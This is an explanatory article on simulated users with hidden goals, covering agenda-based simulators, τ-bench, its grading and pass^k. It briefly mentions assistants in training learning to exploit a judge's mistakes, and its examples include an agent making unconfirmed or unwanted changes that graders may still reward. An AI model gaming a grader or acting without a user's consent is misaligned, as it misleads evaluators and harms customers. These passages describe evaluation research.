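# Simulated users with secret task goals for training and evaluating multi-turn assistants

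## What a simulated user with a secret goal is

A simulated user is a program that plays the human side of a conversation with an AI assistant. Researchers use these programs to test assistants, and increasingly to train them, on tasks that take several messages, such as changing a flight or fixing software. Before the conversation begins, the simulated user receives a description of what the person it plays wants. The assistant does not see this description and has to learn the goal through the conversation. Afterward, a grader determines whether the assistant met the goal.

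Today the simulated user and the assistant are usually both large language models, programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to continue a text plausibly. The setup is older than these models. *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (2016), which follows an earlier rule-based method called agenda-based simulation, describes an assistant that "knows nothing about the user goal" but must help the user reach it.

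### One conversation and three views of it

In an invented example, a customer has bought a blue backpack from an online shop. The simulated user's instructions are to exchange it for the same model in grey if that is in stock, and otherwise to keep the blue one. According to the instructions, the customer has lost the order number and remembers only the email address on the account.

The simulated user first says that the backpack is the wrong colour and asks for a swap. The assistant is an agent, meaning that it can use tools, which here are functions that look up and change the shop's records. It asks for the order number, but the customer doesn't have it, so the assistant asks for an email address and finds the order that way. It then asks which colour the customer would like. A stock check shows that grey has sold out but black is available. A careful assistant reports this and asks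 what to do. The simulated user answers that the order should stay as it is, and the conversation ends with the records unchanged. A hastier assistant sends a black backpack without asking. Its messages may read just as well, but the final records contain an exchange that the customer did not want.

The parties to this conversation work from different information:

| | Simulated user | Assistant | Grader |
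|---|---|---|---|
| The secret goal | yes | no | yes |
| The messages | yes | yes | yes |
| Tool calls and their results (orders, stock) | only what the assistant reports | yes | yes |
| The shop's rules | no | yes | yes |
| The correct final state of the records | no | no | yes |

The division in the table is typical, though details vary between benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), and some give the simulated user a few tools of its own. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) introduces a benchmark of business workflows in which each user message after the opening request comes from one call to a language model. The model's input is the private task description and the part of the history that a user could see. It doesn't include tool errors or the state of the database unless the task description or the conversation mentions them.

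The task reward is the grader's judgment of the outcome. In τ-bench, a widely used benchmark of customer-service conversations by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025), the grader compares the database at the end of the conversation with its correct final state. An assistant that ignored the backpack customer would pass that test alone, since the correct outcome was no change. As *Lost in Simulation* (2026) describes, τ-bench also requires the assistant's replies to contain any information the task calls for, and the grader searches the text for it.

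### The formal version

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, give a compact statement of the set-up. Write z for the secret goal, uₜ for the user's message at turn t, and aₜ for the assistant's reply. The history available to the assistant when it must reply is

oₜ = (u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂, …, uₜ).

The assistant follows a policy π, a rule that assigns probabilities to possible replies, and the user (real or simulated) follows a rule U:

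aₜ ~ π( · | oₜ)

uₜ₊₁ ~ U( · | z, oₜ, aₜ)

The sign ~ means that the item on the left is drawn at random from the probabilities on the right. At the end, a grader assigns a reward R(z, o), where o is the whole conversation. A good policy earns a high average reward over many different goals. The user's rule and the reward both take the goal z as an input, but the assistant's policy does not. If the assistant has tools, their calls and results are added to its history. Of that history, the user's rule uses only the part the user can see.

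In this formulation, the user is the transition function, the rule that determines how the world responds to an action. Replacing one simulated user with another therefore changes the problem the assistant has to solve, even if the goals and scoring rules stay the same.

The standard model of step-by-step choice is the Markov decision process. At each step a decision-maker observes the current state, picks an action and collects a reward, and the next state depends on the present state and the action. Dialogue does not fit, because part of the state is in the user's head. *Conversational Agents* (2022), a survey, lists the user's goal among the things that a dialogue system cannot know with certainty. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, drops the assumption that the state is visible. The decision-maker holds a belief, a probability for each possible state, and revises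 it as evidence comes in. With b(z) for the probability that the goal is z, Bayes' rule gives

bₜ₊₁(z) ∝ bₜ(z) · U(uₜ₊₁ | z, oₜ, aₜ).

In words, a goal gains probability if a user with that goal would have been likely to write the message that arrived.

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the grey backpack has sold out, and the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that the customer would accept black and a 40% chance that they would rather keep the blue one. Sending black without asking would therefore be wrong 40% of the time. Suppose the assistant asks instead, and the customer replies that it should leave the order alone. If a customer who would accept black gives that reply 5% of the time, and one who wouldn't gives it 90% of the time, the probability that the customer would accept black falls from 0.6 to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.36), or about 0.08. Leaving the order alone now has about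 an 8% chance of being wrong, compared with 40% for sending black without asking. An assistant that knew the customer's goal from the start would gain nothing from asking.

A simpler special case is the hidden-goal Markov decision process, in which the user's goal is the only unknown. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) uses it for robots that must infer what their operator is trying to do. Customer service does not quite fit this case, because the assistant also does not know what is in stock until it checks. A language-model assistant does not normally keep an explicit table of beliefs. Its policy maps the history directly to a reply, so the POMDP describes the problem the assistant faces rather than how it computes the reply.

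### Why the goal stays secret

An assistant that received the whole goal in advance would only have to carry out an order. Asking the right question, taking in the answer and checking before an irreversible step would not affect the result, and those are the skills a multi-turn conversation is supposed to exercise. The same problem occurs if the simulated user volunteers everything. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) describes a telephone-support task meant to make the assistant collect the user's name and number. The simulated user gave both in its opening message, so the assistant had nothing left to collect.

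*Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents work through dialogue with a simulated user, provides evidence that the later turns give agents something they need. When the simulated user was removed after the first message and the agents worked alone, performance fell significantly across models.

Real users also tend to reveal only part of what they want at first. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, split the aims of real chatbot conversations into separate pieces of information and found that, in conversations of up to six turns, people's first messages conveyed 56% of these pieces on average. But a simulated user's secret goal is usually complete from the start, while a real user's may not be. Real customers may not know whether they would accept black until they hear that grey is unavailable, whereas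 the simulated user in the example has its answer before the first message.

### Why programs stand in for people

Recruiting people takes money and time, and experiments with them are hard to repeat. Balog and Zhai (2024), in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, point out that even the same person will not behave the same way twice, because they learn from the first attempt. Comparing this year's assistant with next year's therefore means recruiting again. A simulated user can be run with the same instructions for both assistants. Because language models choose their words partly at random, repeating a test under the same conditions will not reproduce the exact conversation.

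Training an assistant takes too many conversations to rely on human users. Gao, Galley and Li (2018), in *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI*, considered it impractical, except in fairly simple applications, to have a system learn by trial and error with recruited people, and noted that experimenting on a company's actual customers risks giving them bad service. Jain and Sandhu calculate the cost of simulation for a training set of 1,000 tasks with 64 attempts at each, or 64,000 conversations per pass. The simulated user's side costs about $1,100 per pass with one inexpensive model and $3,600 with another that followed its instructions slightly better. By comparison, an experiment in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) needed 451 participants to run the 165 tasks of τ-bench with human users.

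### Evaluation and training

Evaluation combines a fixed assistant's rewards over many conversations into a score, while training uses the rewards to change the assistant. The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards. This method suits conversation, where many different replies may lead to the same good outcome, because no one has to supply the correct reply to each message.

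A common variant for language models is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model attempts the same task several times, and the method compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, usually dividing the difference by the group's standard deviation. If three of eight conversations about the backpack succeed (reward 1) and five fail (reward 0), the average is 0.375. Each success then gets a weight of about 1.3 and each failure about -0.8, and training shifts the model towards what it did in the successful conversations. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Suh and colleagues use GRPO to train assistants, while Gul and colleagues use it to train the simulated user.

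Many goals, such as getting a letter rewritten in a warmer tone, leave no database record that a program could compare with a correct one. For these goals, the reward often comes from a language-model judge, a model that reads the conversation and grades it against written criteria. Suh and colleagues gave two judges each conversation along with the secret goal, and used the average of their marks out of ten as the reward. Judges make mistakes, and an assistant in training can learn to exploit those mistakes, so the same team used different judges for one of its final tests. Jain and Sandhu measured some judging mistakes directly. Among 658 telephone-support conversations, they found 54 in which the simulated user had failed to carry out a required action on its device. Their judge had passed the simulated user on every criterion in 23 of those 54.

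Simulated users also need different qualities for training and for evaluation. *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access* (Bernard and Balog, 2024) proposes that a simulated user for training should behave as much like real users as possible, turn by turn, while one for evaluation should predict how well an assistant would do with real users. For evaluation, ranking assistants correctly is not enough. In the paper's illustration, two assistants score 0.1 and 0.2 with people. One simulator gives them 0.05 and 0.8, and another gives them 0.15 and 0.25. Both rank the assistants correctly, but the first greatly exaggerates the difference. In a small initial experiment, Bernard and Balog also found cases where the simulator with the more lifelike behaviour gave the worse prediction. That experiment is too limited to generalise from, but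 it is evidence against assuming that one simulated user will serve both purposes.

### Instruction fidelity and human realism

A simulated user can be "good" in two further senses. Instruction fidelity is how exactly it follows its instructions: whether it mentions every condition, invents nothing, and waits to be asked when told to. Human realism is how closely it behaves like real people. Jain and Sandhu measure only fidelity, and warn against treating a high score as evidence of realism.

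A simulated user can convey more of its goal than another and still pass as human less often. Gul and colleagues had a range of simulated users act out 2,000 goals taken from real chatbot conversations. They measured how much of each goal the simulated user conveyed, and whether at least one of three automatic detectors classified its messages as human-written. GPT-5.6-Sol, a general-purpose model instructed to play a user, conveyed 79.7% of the goal on average but passed as human in only 10.2% of conversations. UserLM-8B, a smaller model trained on messages that people had written to chatbots, conveyed 64.2% and passed in 50.2%. The real conversations conveyed 96.0%. "Human" has a narrow meaning in these figures because two of the three detectors were trained on a single collection of chatbot conversations without tool use, but the gap between the two kinds of simulator is far too wide for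 that to explain it.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) observe in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* that a simulated user may sound natural and still approve broken work.

In the backpack example, a simulated user with high fidelity and low realism might answer every question in complete, courteous sentences and state its condition about grey at exactly the right moment. An assistant could do very well with this user and then struggle with a real customer who types half a sentence and ignores the question. A simulated user with low fidelity and high realism might write just like that customer but never mention that only grey will do. If the assistant then sends a black backpack, the grader records a failure that the simulated user caused.

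## Agenda-based simulators in task-oriented dialogue

Task-oriented dialogue is conversation meant to complete a specific task, such as booking a table. In the late 1990s, systems for this kind of dialogue usually took speech as input and worked as a chain of components. A speech recogniser turned sound into words, and a language-understanding component turned the words into a dialogue act, a symbolic representation of the utterance's function, such as inform(area=centre). A dialogue manager then chose the system's next act, and two more components put that act into words and spoke it. Designers wrote the dialogue manager's policy, its rule for choosing acts, by hand, deciding for example when to ask an open question and when to check that the recogniser's output was correct.

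Researchers hoped to learn the policy from data instead, but they had far too few conversations. Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006), in *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques*, point out that even a trivial problem easily has more than 100,000 combinations of dialogue states and system actions. One system they cite had about 10⁸⁷ possible states, while the annotated collections of the time typically held about a thousand conversations. A larger collection would have helped only partly, because recordings show how people responded to the recorded system's actions, and a learner also needs to know how they would respond to actions that system never tried.

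There was often no suitable collection of conversations for a new system. Developers could have a person secretly play the system and record the results, but this was slow, and people talking to a hidden person do not talk quite as they would to a machine. They could also write a working system by hand first, but that was the work they wanted to avoid. A simulated user could instead supply as many conversations as the learner needed and respond to whatever the learner tried.

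### The bigram model and its contradictions

Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed an early statistical simulated user in 1997. It is a bigram model, meaning that it predicts each item from the one just before it:

P(aᵤ | aₛ)

Here aₛ is the system's last act and aᵤ is the user's reply. The model works with dialogue acts, so it does not have to reproduce the variety of human wording or speech.

It also has no memory and no goal. In an example from Schatzmann and colleagues' survey, the simulated user tells a flight-booking system that it is flying from New York, then answers the next question by saying that it is going to New York. Each reply suits its question, but the two are inconsistent. Suppose, for illustration, that ten cities are equally likely as the answer to either question. In one conversation in ten, the user will ask to fly from a city to itself. If the system mishears the departure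 city and asks again, the user will name a different city from before nine times out of ten. With no goal behind the answers, a dialogue manager cannot learn to find out what the user wants.

In later work, the same three researchers limited the simulated user to replies that made sense for the system's question. When the system asked for a destination, for instance, one probability determined whether the user gave it, and another set determined how many further details the user volunteered. These probabilities set how cooperative and forthcoming the user was. The simulator was good enough to expose faults in dialogue strategies and to train new ones by reinforcement learning. But each reply still depended only on the system's last turn, so the user kept changing its mind and repeating itself, and conversations were often too long.

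Scheffler and Young removed the contradictions by giving the user a goal that stayed fixed for the whole conversation. The goal was a table of slots (fields such as a departure city or a date) and their values. They drew a network of every path a conversation could take. Some choices in the network were random, such as whether a caller to a cinema mumbled, while others depended on the goal, such as whether the caller asked for a list of films or for showtimes. This worked, but each new task required redrawing much of the network.

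Pietquin's version did without the network. He kept the Levin model's probabilities and made them depend on the goal:

P(provide x | request x, goal)

In the notation of the previous section, this step makes the user's rule U depend on the secret goal z. Pietquin also gave each slot a priority, which determined how readily the user would give up their wish for that slot, and a counter of how often the user had stated it. A user who had to repeat the same city too many times could become more likely to hang up. He set all these probabilities by hand and did not test them on real conversations.

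Schatzmann, Georgila and Young (2005), in *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, compared simulated users with real ones, using 697 recorded conversations about flights, hotels and rental cars. They could not train the bigram and Levin models as originally described, because with a separate probability for every city, most combinations hardly ever occurred in the data. They took the values from a fixed goal instead, which made the simulated user consistent. However, none of the models reproduced the variety of real users, and simple statistics were still enough to distinguish simulated conversations from real ones.

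### The agenda

Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues (2007), in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, kept the explicit goal and replaced the map of possible conversations with a stack. A stack is a list in which a program adds and removes items only at the top. The simulated user's state S has two parts, an agenda A and a goal G, and the goal has two parts of its own:

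S = (A, G)

G = (C, R)

C holds the constraints, which describe the place the user is looking for, such as a central bar that serves beer. R holds the requests for facts about that place, such as its name and telephone number. The agenda is the stack of dialogue acts that the user still intends to perform.

Before the conversation, the simulator draws a random goal using the system's database. It turns each constraint into an inform act and each request into a request act, and puts bye() at the bottom of the agenda. From then on, it repeats the same cycle.

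On each user turn, the program pops n acts off the top of the stack and outputs them as the user's turn. The order of the stack determines which acts come out, so only n is random at this step. It represents how much initiative the user takes. If there is no data to learn the distribution of n from, any distribution that puts most of its weight on small values will do.

When the system replies, the program first updates the goal and then the agenda, so that the new acts reflect the new goal. It pushes one act onto the stack for each item in the system's act. If the item is a question about a slot, the program pushes an inform act with the answer. If the item contains a mistake about a slot, it pushes a correction, such as negate() or an inform act with the right value. If the item calls for no answer, it pushes an empty act, null(). The program then deletes the empty acts, any duplicates,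 and any requests that the system has already answered.

Schatzmann and colleagues illustrate the method with a user who wants the name, address and telephone number of a central bar serving beer:

| The system's last turn | Agenda, top item first | The user performs |
|---|---|---|
| Greets the user | inform(type=bar), inform(drinks=beer), inform(area=centre), request(name), request(address), request(phone), bye() | the top two acts |
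| Takes the request for a wine bar and asks about price | negate(drinks=beer), inform(price=cheap), inform(area=centre), request(name), request(address), request(phone), bye() | the top act |
| Checks that the user wants beer | affirm(), inform(price=cheap), inform(area=centre), request(name), request(address), request(phone), bye() | the top three acts |
| Recommends a bar, giving its name and address | request(phone), bye() | the top act |
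| Gives the number | bye() | the last act |

The stack starts with seven acts, and the user's opening turn leaves five. The system's reply gets the drink wrong and asks about price, which pushes a correction and an answer onto the stack and brings the total back to seven. The correction is on top, so the user corrects the drink first and answers the price question one turn later, together with the confirmation and the area. When the system recommends a bar by name and address, the user's requests for the name and address are no longer needed, and the clean-up step removes them before the user can make them.

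The user's original goal did not include a price range. The goal update can add a constraint when the system asks about something new, so this simulated user, like many real ones, may start without a preference and form one when asked.

The goal can also change when nothing in the database matches. Suppose the system had answered that no cheap bar in the centre serves beer. In the 2007 model, a yes-or-no flag for "no match" would then select a small set of probabilities for what happens to the constraints. The program may change one, for example to drinks=dontcare, or leave them all unchanged. If the designer had set the chance of giving up on beer at 0.3, in about three out of ten such conversations the user would tell the system that any drink will do, and in the rest it might keep insisting on beer. The backpack customer's instructions in the previous section specify what to do if grey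 is sold out, but the agenda model chooses at random, so the same user might compromise in one conversation and refuse in the next.

### Trials with people

Schatzmann and colleagues set all the simulator's probabilities by hand and used it to train a dialogue manager that treated conversation as a POMDP, the partially observable decision problem described in the previous section. The dialogue manager earned 20 points for success and lost one point per turn. Its policy started out random, and its reward levelled off at about 14 points after roughly 25,000 simulated conversations.

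The team then tested the finished policy with 40 people, who held 160 conversations about bars, hotels and restaurants in an invented town. Although the speech recogniser's word error rate was about 30%, the system recommended a correct venue in 145 conversations (90.6%), after 5.59 turns on average. The trial did not compare the system with any other. Every task also had a solution, so people seldom had reason to give up a constraint. Still, the trial showed that a policy learned entirely from a simulator with hand-set parameters could work with real speakers.

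Hand-set probabilities were a temporary measure, and a follow-up paper, *Statistical User Simulation with a Hidden Agenda*, called training on real conversations "an important next step". But a recording contains only what the user said, not the stack behind it. Schatzmann and Young (2009), in *Hidden Agenda User Simulation Model*, therefore used expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating the hidden quantities (here, the likely agendas behind the recorded turns) and adjusting the model's probabilities to fit those estimates. They compared the result with a hand-written agenda simulator that had taken several months to refine.

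Thirty-six people who had never taken part in such a study tried each of three dialogue policies twice. They believed they had completed the task in 70 of 72 conversations (97.2%) with the policy from the trained simulator, and in 60 of 72 (83.3%) with the policy from the hand-written simulator. The objective performance score was also higher for the policy from the trained simulator, at 83.15 against 72.21.

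However, both simulators were poor predictors of these scores. At low rates of recognition error, people's conversations scored about 80 points, while tests had given about 95 on the hand-written simulator and less than 60 on the trained one. The simulation runs had ranked the two policies correctly but were wrong about a third, which Schatzmann and Young had trained with simulated recognition errors. That training made the policy more robust in simulation, but with people it did worse on most measures than its counterpart trained without errors, because real users coped with misrecognition much better than the simulated ones. The trained simulator produced the better policy even though its forecast was less accurate, an early case of the conflict between training and evaluation that Bernard and Balog later described.

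### Neural simulators before large language models

By 2016 researchers had begun to replace hand-written rules for the user's behaviour with neural networks. In *A Sequence-to-Sequence Model for User Simulation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, El Asri, He and Suleman (2016) used one network to encode the conversation history and another to generate the user's next dialogue acts one at a time. For every turn so far, the input included what the system had just done, where it had misunderstood the user, the constraints the user had already stated, and the requests still open.

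The sequence-to-sequence model was trained on 1,612 conversations in which people with assigned goals looked for a restaurant. It was then tested on predicting the acts of real users in other conversations. Results are given as F-scores, which combine the share of predicted acts that were right with the share of real acts that the model predicted, and 1 is perfect. On conversations with a dialogue manager absent from the training data, the bigram model scored 0.09, an agenda-based model 0.18 and the sequence-to-sequence model 0.27. A simpler network, which chose from a fixed list of 54 combinations of acts, scored 0.29.

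All of these scores are low, partly because the measure is strict. If a real person answered a question about food and the simulator mentioned the price, the simulator loses credit for a reply that another person might well have given. El Asri and colleagues left training a dialogue system with their simulator to future work, so the scores do not show whether a better match to recorded users yields a better assistant. Their network also had help remembering the goal. Fixed rules tracked which constraints and requests were still open, much as the agenda did, and in the main version the program picked at random which of the remaining slots the user would mention next.

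### Six simulators and the systems they trained

Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, tested how different simulators affect the systems trained with them. They built six simulators for the same task, using the restaurant conversations in MultiWOZ, a public collection of task-oriented dialogues.

Three of the six simulators chose their acts with an agenda, and the other three used a network trained on the 1,310 restaurant conversations. The simulators also differed in how they put acts into words. Template simulators filled in sentences that experts had written, and retrieval simulators looked up something a person in the collection had said in a similar situation. One agenda simulator generated its sentences with a small neural network, and one learned simulator used a single network for everything from understanding to wording.

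The team trained one dialogue system against each simulator, with a reward of 1 for success, −1 for failure and −0.1 for each additional turn. In early runs, two-thirds of the goals were requests for information and one-third involved a reservation. This imbalance pushed the system towards giving information, so the team added reservation goals until there were equal numbers of each.

They then tested each system with the simulator it had trained with, with all six simulators (200 conversations each), and with 100 crowdworkers who had received goals of the same kind. The crowdworkers reported whether the system had solved the problem (scored as 1), partly solved it (0.5) or failed (0). Separately, ten volunteers read conversations between each simulator and a rule-based system and rated the simulator.

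| Simulator used for training | Readers' overall rating of the simulator | Success with that simulator | Average success with all six | Problem solved, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda, templates | 4.50 | 97.5% | 82.0% | 0.81 |
| Agenda, retrieval | 3.74 | 90.0% | 93.5% | 0.91 |
| Agenda, generated text | 3.36 | 95.0% | 88.2% | 0.90 |
| Learned, templates | 4.74 | 99.0% | 61.6% | 0.78 |
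| Learned, retrieval | 4.01 | 93.5% | 57.3% | 0.82 |
| Learned, single network | 2.64 | 77.0% | 46.1% | 0.61 |

A system's success rate with its own simulator was a poor guide to how well it did with people. The system with the highest rate, 99%, scored only 0.78 with the crowdworkers, while the system that did best with them had a rate of 90% with its simulator. Readers' ratings of the simulators were also a poor guide. Readers gave their highest rating to the learned simulator with templates, whose dialogues were fluent and coherent, but the agenda simulator with retrieved sentences trained a more useful system. The 95% confidence intervals for the scores with people do not overlap for the systems trained with these two simulators. They do overlap for some closer pairs, and the two best systems are indistinguishable.

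In tests across simulators, systems trained with agenda simulators succeeded in 77% to 98.5% of conversations with the learned simulators, while systems trained with learned simulators succeeded in 20% to 35.5% of conversations with the agenda simulators. Shi and colleagues attributed the difference to the range of situations each simulator produced. For example, one agenda rule made the simulated user ask whether there was anything else, so systems trained with it had practice answering. The learned simulators mostly followed common paths in the data and asked this less often, so systems trained with them had less practice when real users asked.

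The average score across all six simulators came much closer to people's judgments than the score from a single simulator. It put the same two systems at the top and the same one at the bottom, but it exaggerated the differences. The system trained with the agenda simulator with generated text and the one trained with the learned retrieval simulator were 31 percentage points apart on this average, while people's scores for them differed by 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shi and colleagues recommended testing against several simulators when testing with people isn't feasible.

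The study covers a single simple domain, and its learned simulators were trained on only 1,310 conversations, so it provides little evidence of how a learned simulator would do with far more data. Its result on variety of wording is probably more general. Among the agenda simulators, the one that retrieved people's own sentences used 383 different words, and the one with templates used 180. The system trained with the template simulator succeeded in only 54% of conversations with the retrieval simulator, while the system trained with the retrieval simulator succeeded in 96% of conversations with the template simulator.

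### What the agenda guaranteed and what it cost

An agenda prevents the simulated user from accidentally forgetting its goal. The simulator stores every constraint in a table and keeps a matching dialogue act on a stack until the user has stated the constraint. If the system gets a constraint wrong, a rule can push a correction onto the stack. The goal changes only through a step the designer wrote for that purpose.

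An agenda user also won't accidentally reveal its whole goal at once, because the designer controls the distribution that determines n, the number of acts per turn. The user can still volunteer information, as in the bar example, where it mentions the area before the system asks. A designer who wants a more reticent user can lower n, and the user will disclose less per turn. A language model given its goal as a paragraph of text offers no such control, and ARGUS, a later simulator, brings back the stack to keep the goal in place.

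Agenda-based simulators took a great deal of work to build for each new domain. Developers had to define the slots and dialogue acts and write rules for how the user responds to every kind of system act. Shi and colleagues found this far from trivial even for restaurant search, because of the many corner cases, and considered it impractical for complicated tasks such as negotiation. Learning the probabilities from data removed only some of this work. Schatzmann and Young still wrote the goal updates as fixed rules, and noted that extending the model to more varied behaviour would take detailed knowledge of the dialogue acts. When Kwan, Wang and colleagues (2022) reviewed the field in *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods*, building a good simulator was still laborious, and researchers still used rule-based simulators in practice.

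The agenda also determines only what the user means, so another component has to produce the wording. In Shi and colleagues' study, each method of doing this had a drawback. Readers rated the agenda simulator with templates 4.07 for fluency but only 2.4 for diversity. With retrieved sentences, diversity rose to 3.9 but fluency fell to 3.50, since a sentence from a similar conversation does not always fit the current one.

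Slots and values also limit the goals a simulated user can have. "A cheap bar in the centre" fits into them easily, but the backpack customer's instructions do not. A designer could add a slot for the colour and rules for the fallback and the missing order number, but the next customer would have a different problem and need different rules.

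## Language models as customers in tool-use benchmarks

In the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, a language model plays the customer from a paragraph of ordinary prose, without slots, dialogue acts or a hand-written rule for each situation. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released τ-bench in June 2024, followed by τ²-bench (2025) and τ³-bench (2026). The original has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. For each task, Yao and colleagues wrote the customer's instructions and recorded the changes that a correct agent would make to the shop's or airline's database.

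### The parts of a task

The customer's instructions are a short passage addressed to "you". A typical passage gives the customer's name and postcode, the request, and what to accept if the first choice is unavailable. Some add a mood, as in "You are in debt and sad today, but very brief."

GPT-4 played the customer in the original experiments. Its system prompt, the text a language model receives before a conversation, contained these instructions. GPT-4 also received the messages exchanged so far before each reply. Grading starts when the simulated user ends the conversation by writing a stop marker.

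Along with its instructions, the simulated user receives general rules for playing a customer. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) prints the successor benchmark's rules in full. The simulated user must write one message at a time, use its own words, and treat anything missing from its instructions as unknown. It must also "disclose information progressively" and wait for the agent to ask, so that the goal doesn't come out all at once. Besides the stop marker, it has one marker for being transferred to another agent and one for situations its instructions don't cover.

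Unlike an agenda, these rules don't bind the simulated user, which is why benchmarks such as UserProxyBench measure how well it obeys.

The agent has a policy document and a set of tools. In the shop, the tools work on a database of 500 customers, 50 kinds of product and 1,000 orders. Seven of the tools can change the records. The policy requires the agent to identify the customer, list the details of any change and get an explicit yes before making it. The agent can exchange items from a delivered order only once, so it has to get the full list of items first. The tools enforce some rules, for example by returning an error if a payment method isn't in the customer's profile, but the agent has to remember the others.

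Yao and colleagues tested how much the policy document matters by removing it. The success rate of GPT-4o, the best agent at the time, fell from 61.2% to 56.8% on the shop tasks, where common sense helps a lot. It fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks, where the rules about baggage and cancellations are harder to guess.

### One exchange, from instructions to score

In the first shop task, the customer, Yusuf Rossi, wants to exchange two items from an order. He wants a similar keyboard with clicky switches, and a thermostat that works with Google Home instead of Apple HomeKit. If the shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with RGB backlighting, he will take one with no backlight. According to his instructions, he is also detail-oriented and wants everything dealt with in one go.

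Yao and colleagues publish a conversation in which GPT-4o fails this task. The simulated user gives the order number and asks about "a couple of exchanges". When GPT-4o requests an email address, the simulated user says it isn't comfortable sharing one and offers the name and postcode, which are enough to find the account. The simulated user's instructions contain no email address, so it makes up a plausible reason for not giving one. GPT-4o then asks for details of the items, and the simulated user describes the keyboard without mentioning the thermostat.

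The keyboard that Rossi wants is out of stock. GPT-4o offers two clicky models, one with a white backlight and one without a backlight, and the simulated user, following its instructions, chooses the one without. GPT-4o lists the details, and after the user confirms them, it makes the exchange, which changes the order's status from "delivered" to "exchange requested". Then the simulated user brings up the thermostat. The shop has a suitable one, but the exchange tool works only on orders with the status "delivered", so it returns an error. GPT-4o transfers the case to a human agent, and the conversation ends.

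The grader computes the reward as a product:

r = r_action × r_output

Each factor is 0 or 1. The first, r_action, depends on the database check, and the second on whether the agent gave the customer the required information. In Rossi's task, a single exchange covering both items produces the correct database. The agent exchanged only the keyboard, so r_action and the reward are both 0, even though the agent completed half the request.

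Yao and colleagues attribute this failure to the agent, because the policy required it to collect all the items before using the exchange tool. The opening message had mentioned more than one exchange, so GPT-4o had good reason to ask about the rest. But the simulated user also contributed. It approved a one-item exchange despite instructions to have everything handled in one go, and the same agent might have succeeded if the user had described both items when asked. Yao and colleagues point out that real customers don't know a shop's rules either, and that an agent should be able to deal with such customers.

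The reward can also be too high. An agent that makes the right exchange without first asking for confirmation breaks the policy but still scores 1.

### Why only one end state can be correct

Since the grader compares the database with a single stored answer, the simulated user's instructions have to lead to that answer however the conversation goes. If the instructions left out the payment method, the simulated user might choose a credit card in one trial and a gift card in the next, and an agent that did exactly as the user asked would fail one of the trials.

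To prevent this, Yao and colleagues drafted each set of instructions, ran a trial with a GPT-4 Turbo agent, read the conversation and tightened the wording, repeating this until they saw no ambiguity. They also ran every shop task more than 40 times and checked those that the agent rarely or never solved. Even so, they traced four of the 40 failed GPT-4o shop conversations they examined to typos or ambiguities in the customer's instructions, which they then corrected.

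This work makes the grading fast and removes the need for a judge. However, the method excludes many ordinary customers. Someone who would be equally happy with either of two keyboards can't appear, because the grader would have to accept both. The method also excludes customers who form a preference during the conversation, or who sometimes give up a wish and sometimes insist on it, as the agenda-based users did.

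The method also leaves out goals that no database record can capture. It does not measure how the agent treats the customer, so a curt, confusing agent that reaches the right end state scores as well as a clear and patient one.

### Repeated trials and pass^k

A company that handles millions of requests needs an agent that succeeds every time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent trials of the same task. If an agent has succeeded in c of n trials, the estimate for that task is

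C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The benchmark's figure is the average over all tasks.

If an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 trials and k = 4, there are 15 ways to choose four trials from the six successes and 70 ways to choose four from all eight. The estimated chance of four successes in a row is therefore 15/70, or about 0.21, compared with 0.75 for a single trial.

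The similar-looking pass@k, common in programming benchmarks, is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds. In the same example, pass@4 is 1 because any four of the eight trials include a success. It makes sense when a program can check several attempts and keep the one that works, but a customer-service agent normally has one attempt.

In the shop, GPT-4o's average success rate (pass^1) was about 61%, and its pass^8 was below 25%. If every task had been equally hard and the trials independent, pass^8 would have been about 2%. The actual figure was much higher because GPT-4o solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

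The simulated user also contributes to variation in pass^k. Yao and colleagues set temperature, which controls how much chance enters a language model's choice of words, to 0 for the agents and 1 for the simulated user. Most differences between trials of the same task therefore probably began with something the simulated user wrote. The metric is meant to expose unreliable agents, such as one that fails because the user phrased a request differently, but it also falls when the simulated user makes a mistake that no agent could repair.

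Suppose the simulated user makes such a mistake in 12% of conversations, at random. A perfect agent would then look inconsistent, with a pass^1 of 0.88, a pass^4 of 0.60 and a pass^8 of 0.36. If the mistakes always fell on the same 12% of tasks, all three figures would be 0.88.

### Simulated users that reason or check their drafts

Yao and colleagues tried three ways of making the simulated user follow its instructions more closely. With react, the simulated user writes out its reasoning before each message. With verify, a language model checks each draft, and the simulated user writes new drafts until one passes. Reflection also uses a checker, but the simulated user revises its draft instead of starting again.

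They ran the airline tasks with a GPT-4o agent and, for each strategy, read 50 of the failed conversations to decide who was at fault:

| Strategy | Agent's success rate | Failures caused by the simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 36.7% | 1 of 50 |
| React | 30.0% | 1 of 50 |
| Verify | 39.3% | 2 of 50 |
| Reflection | 40.6% | 2 of 50 |

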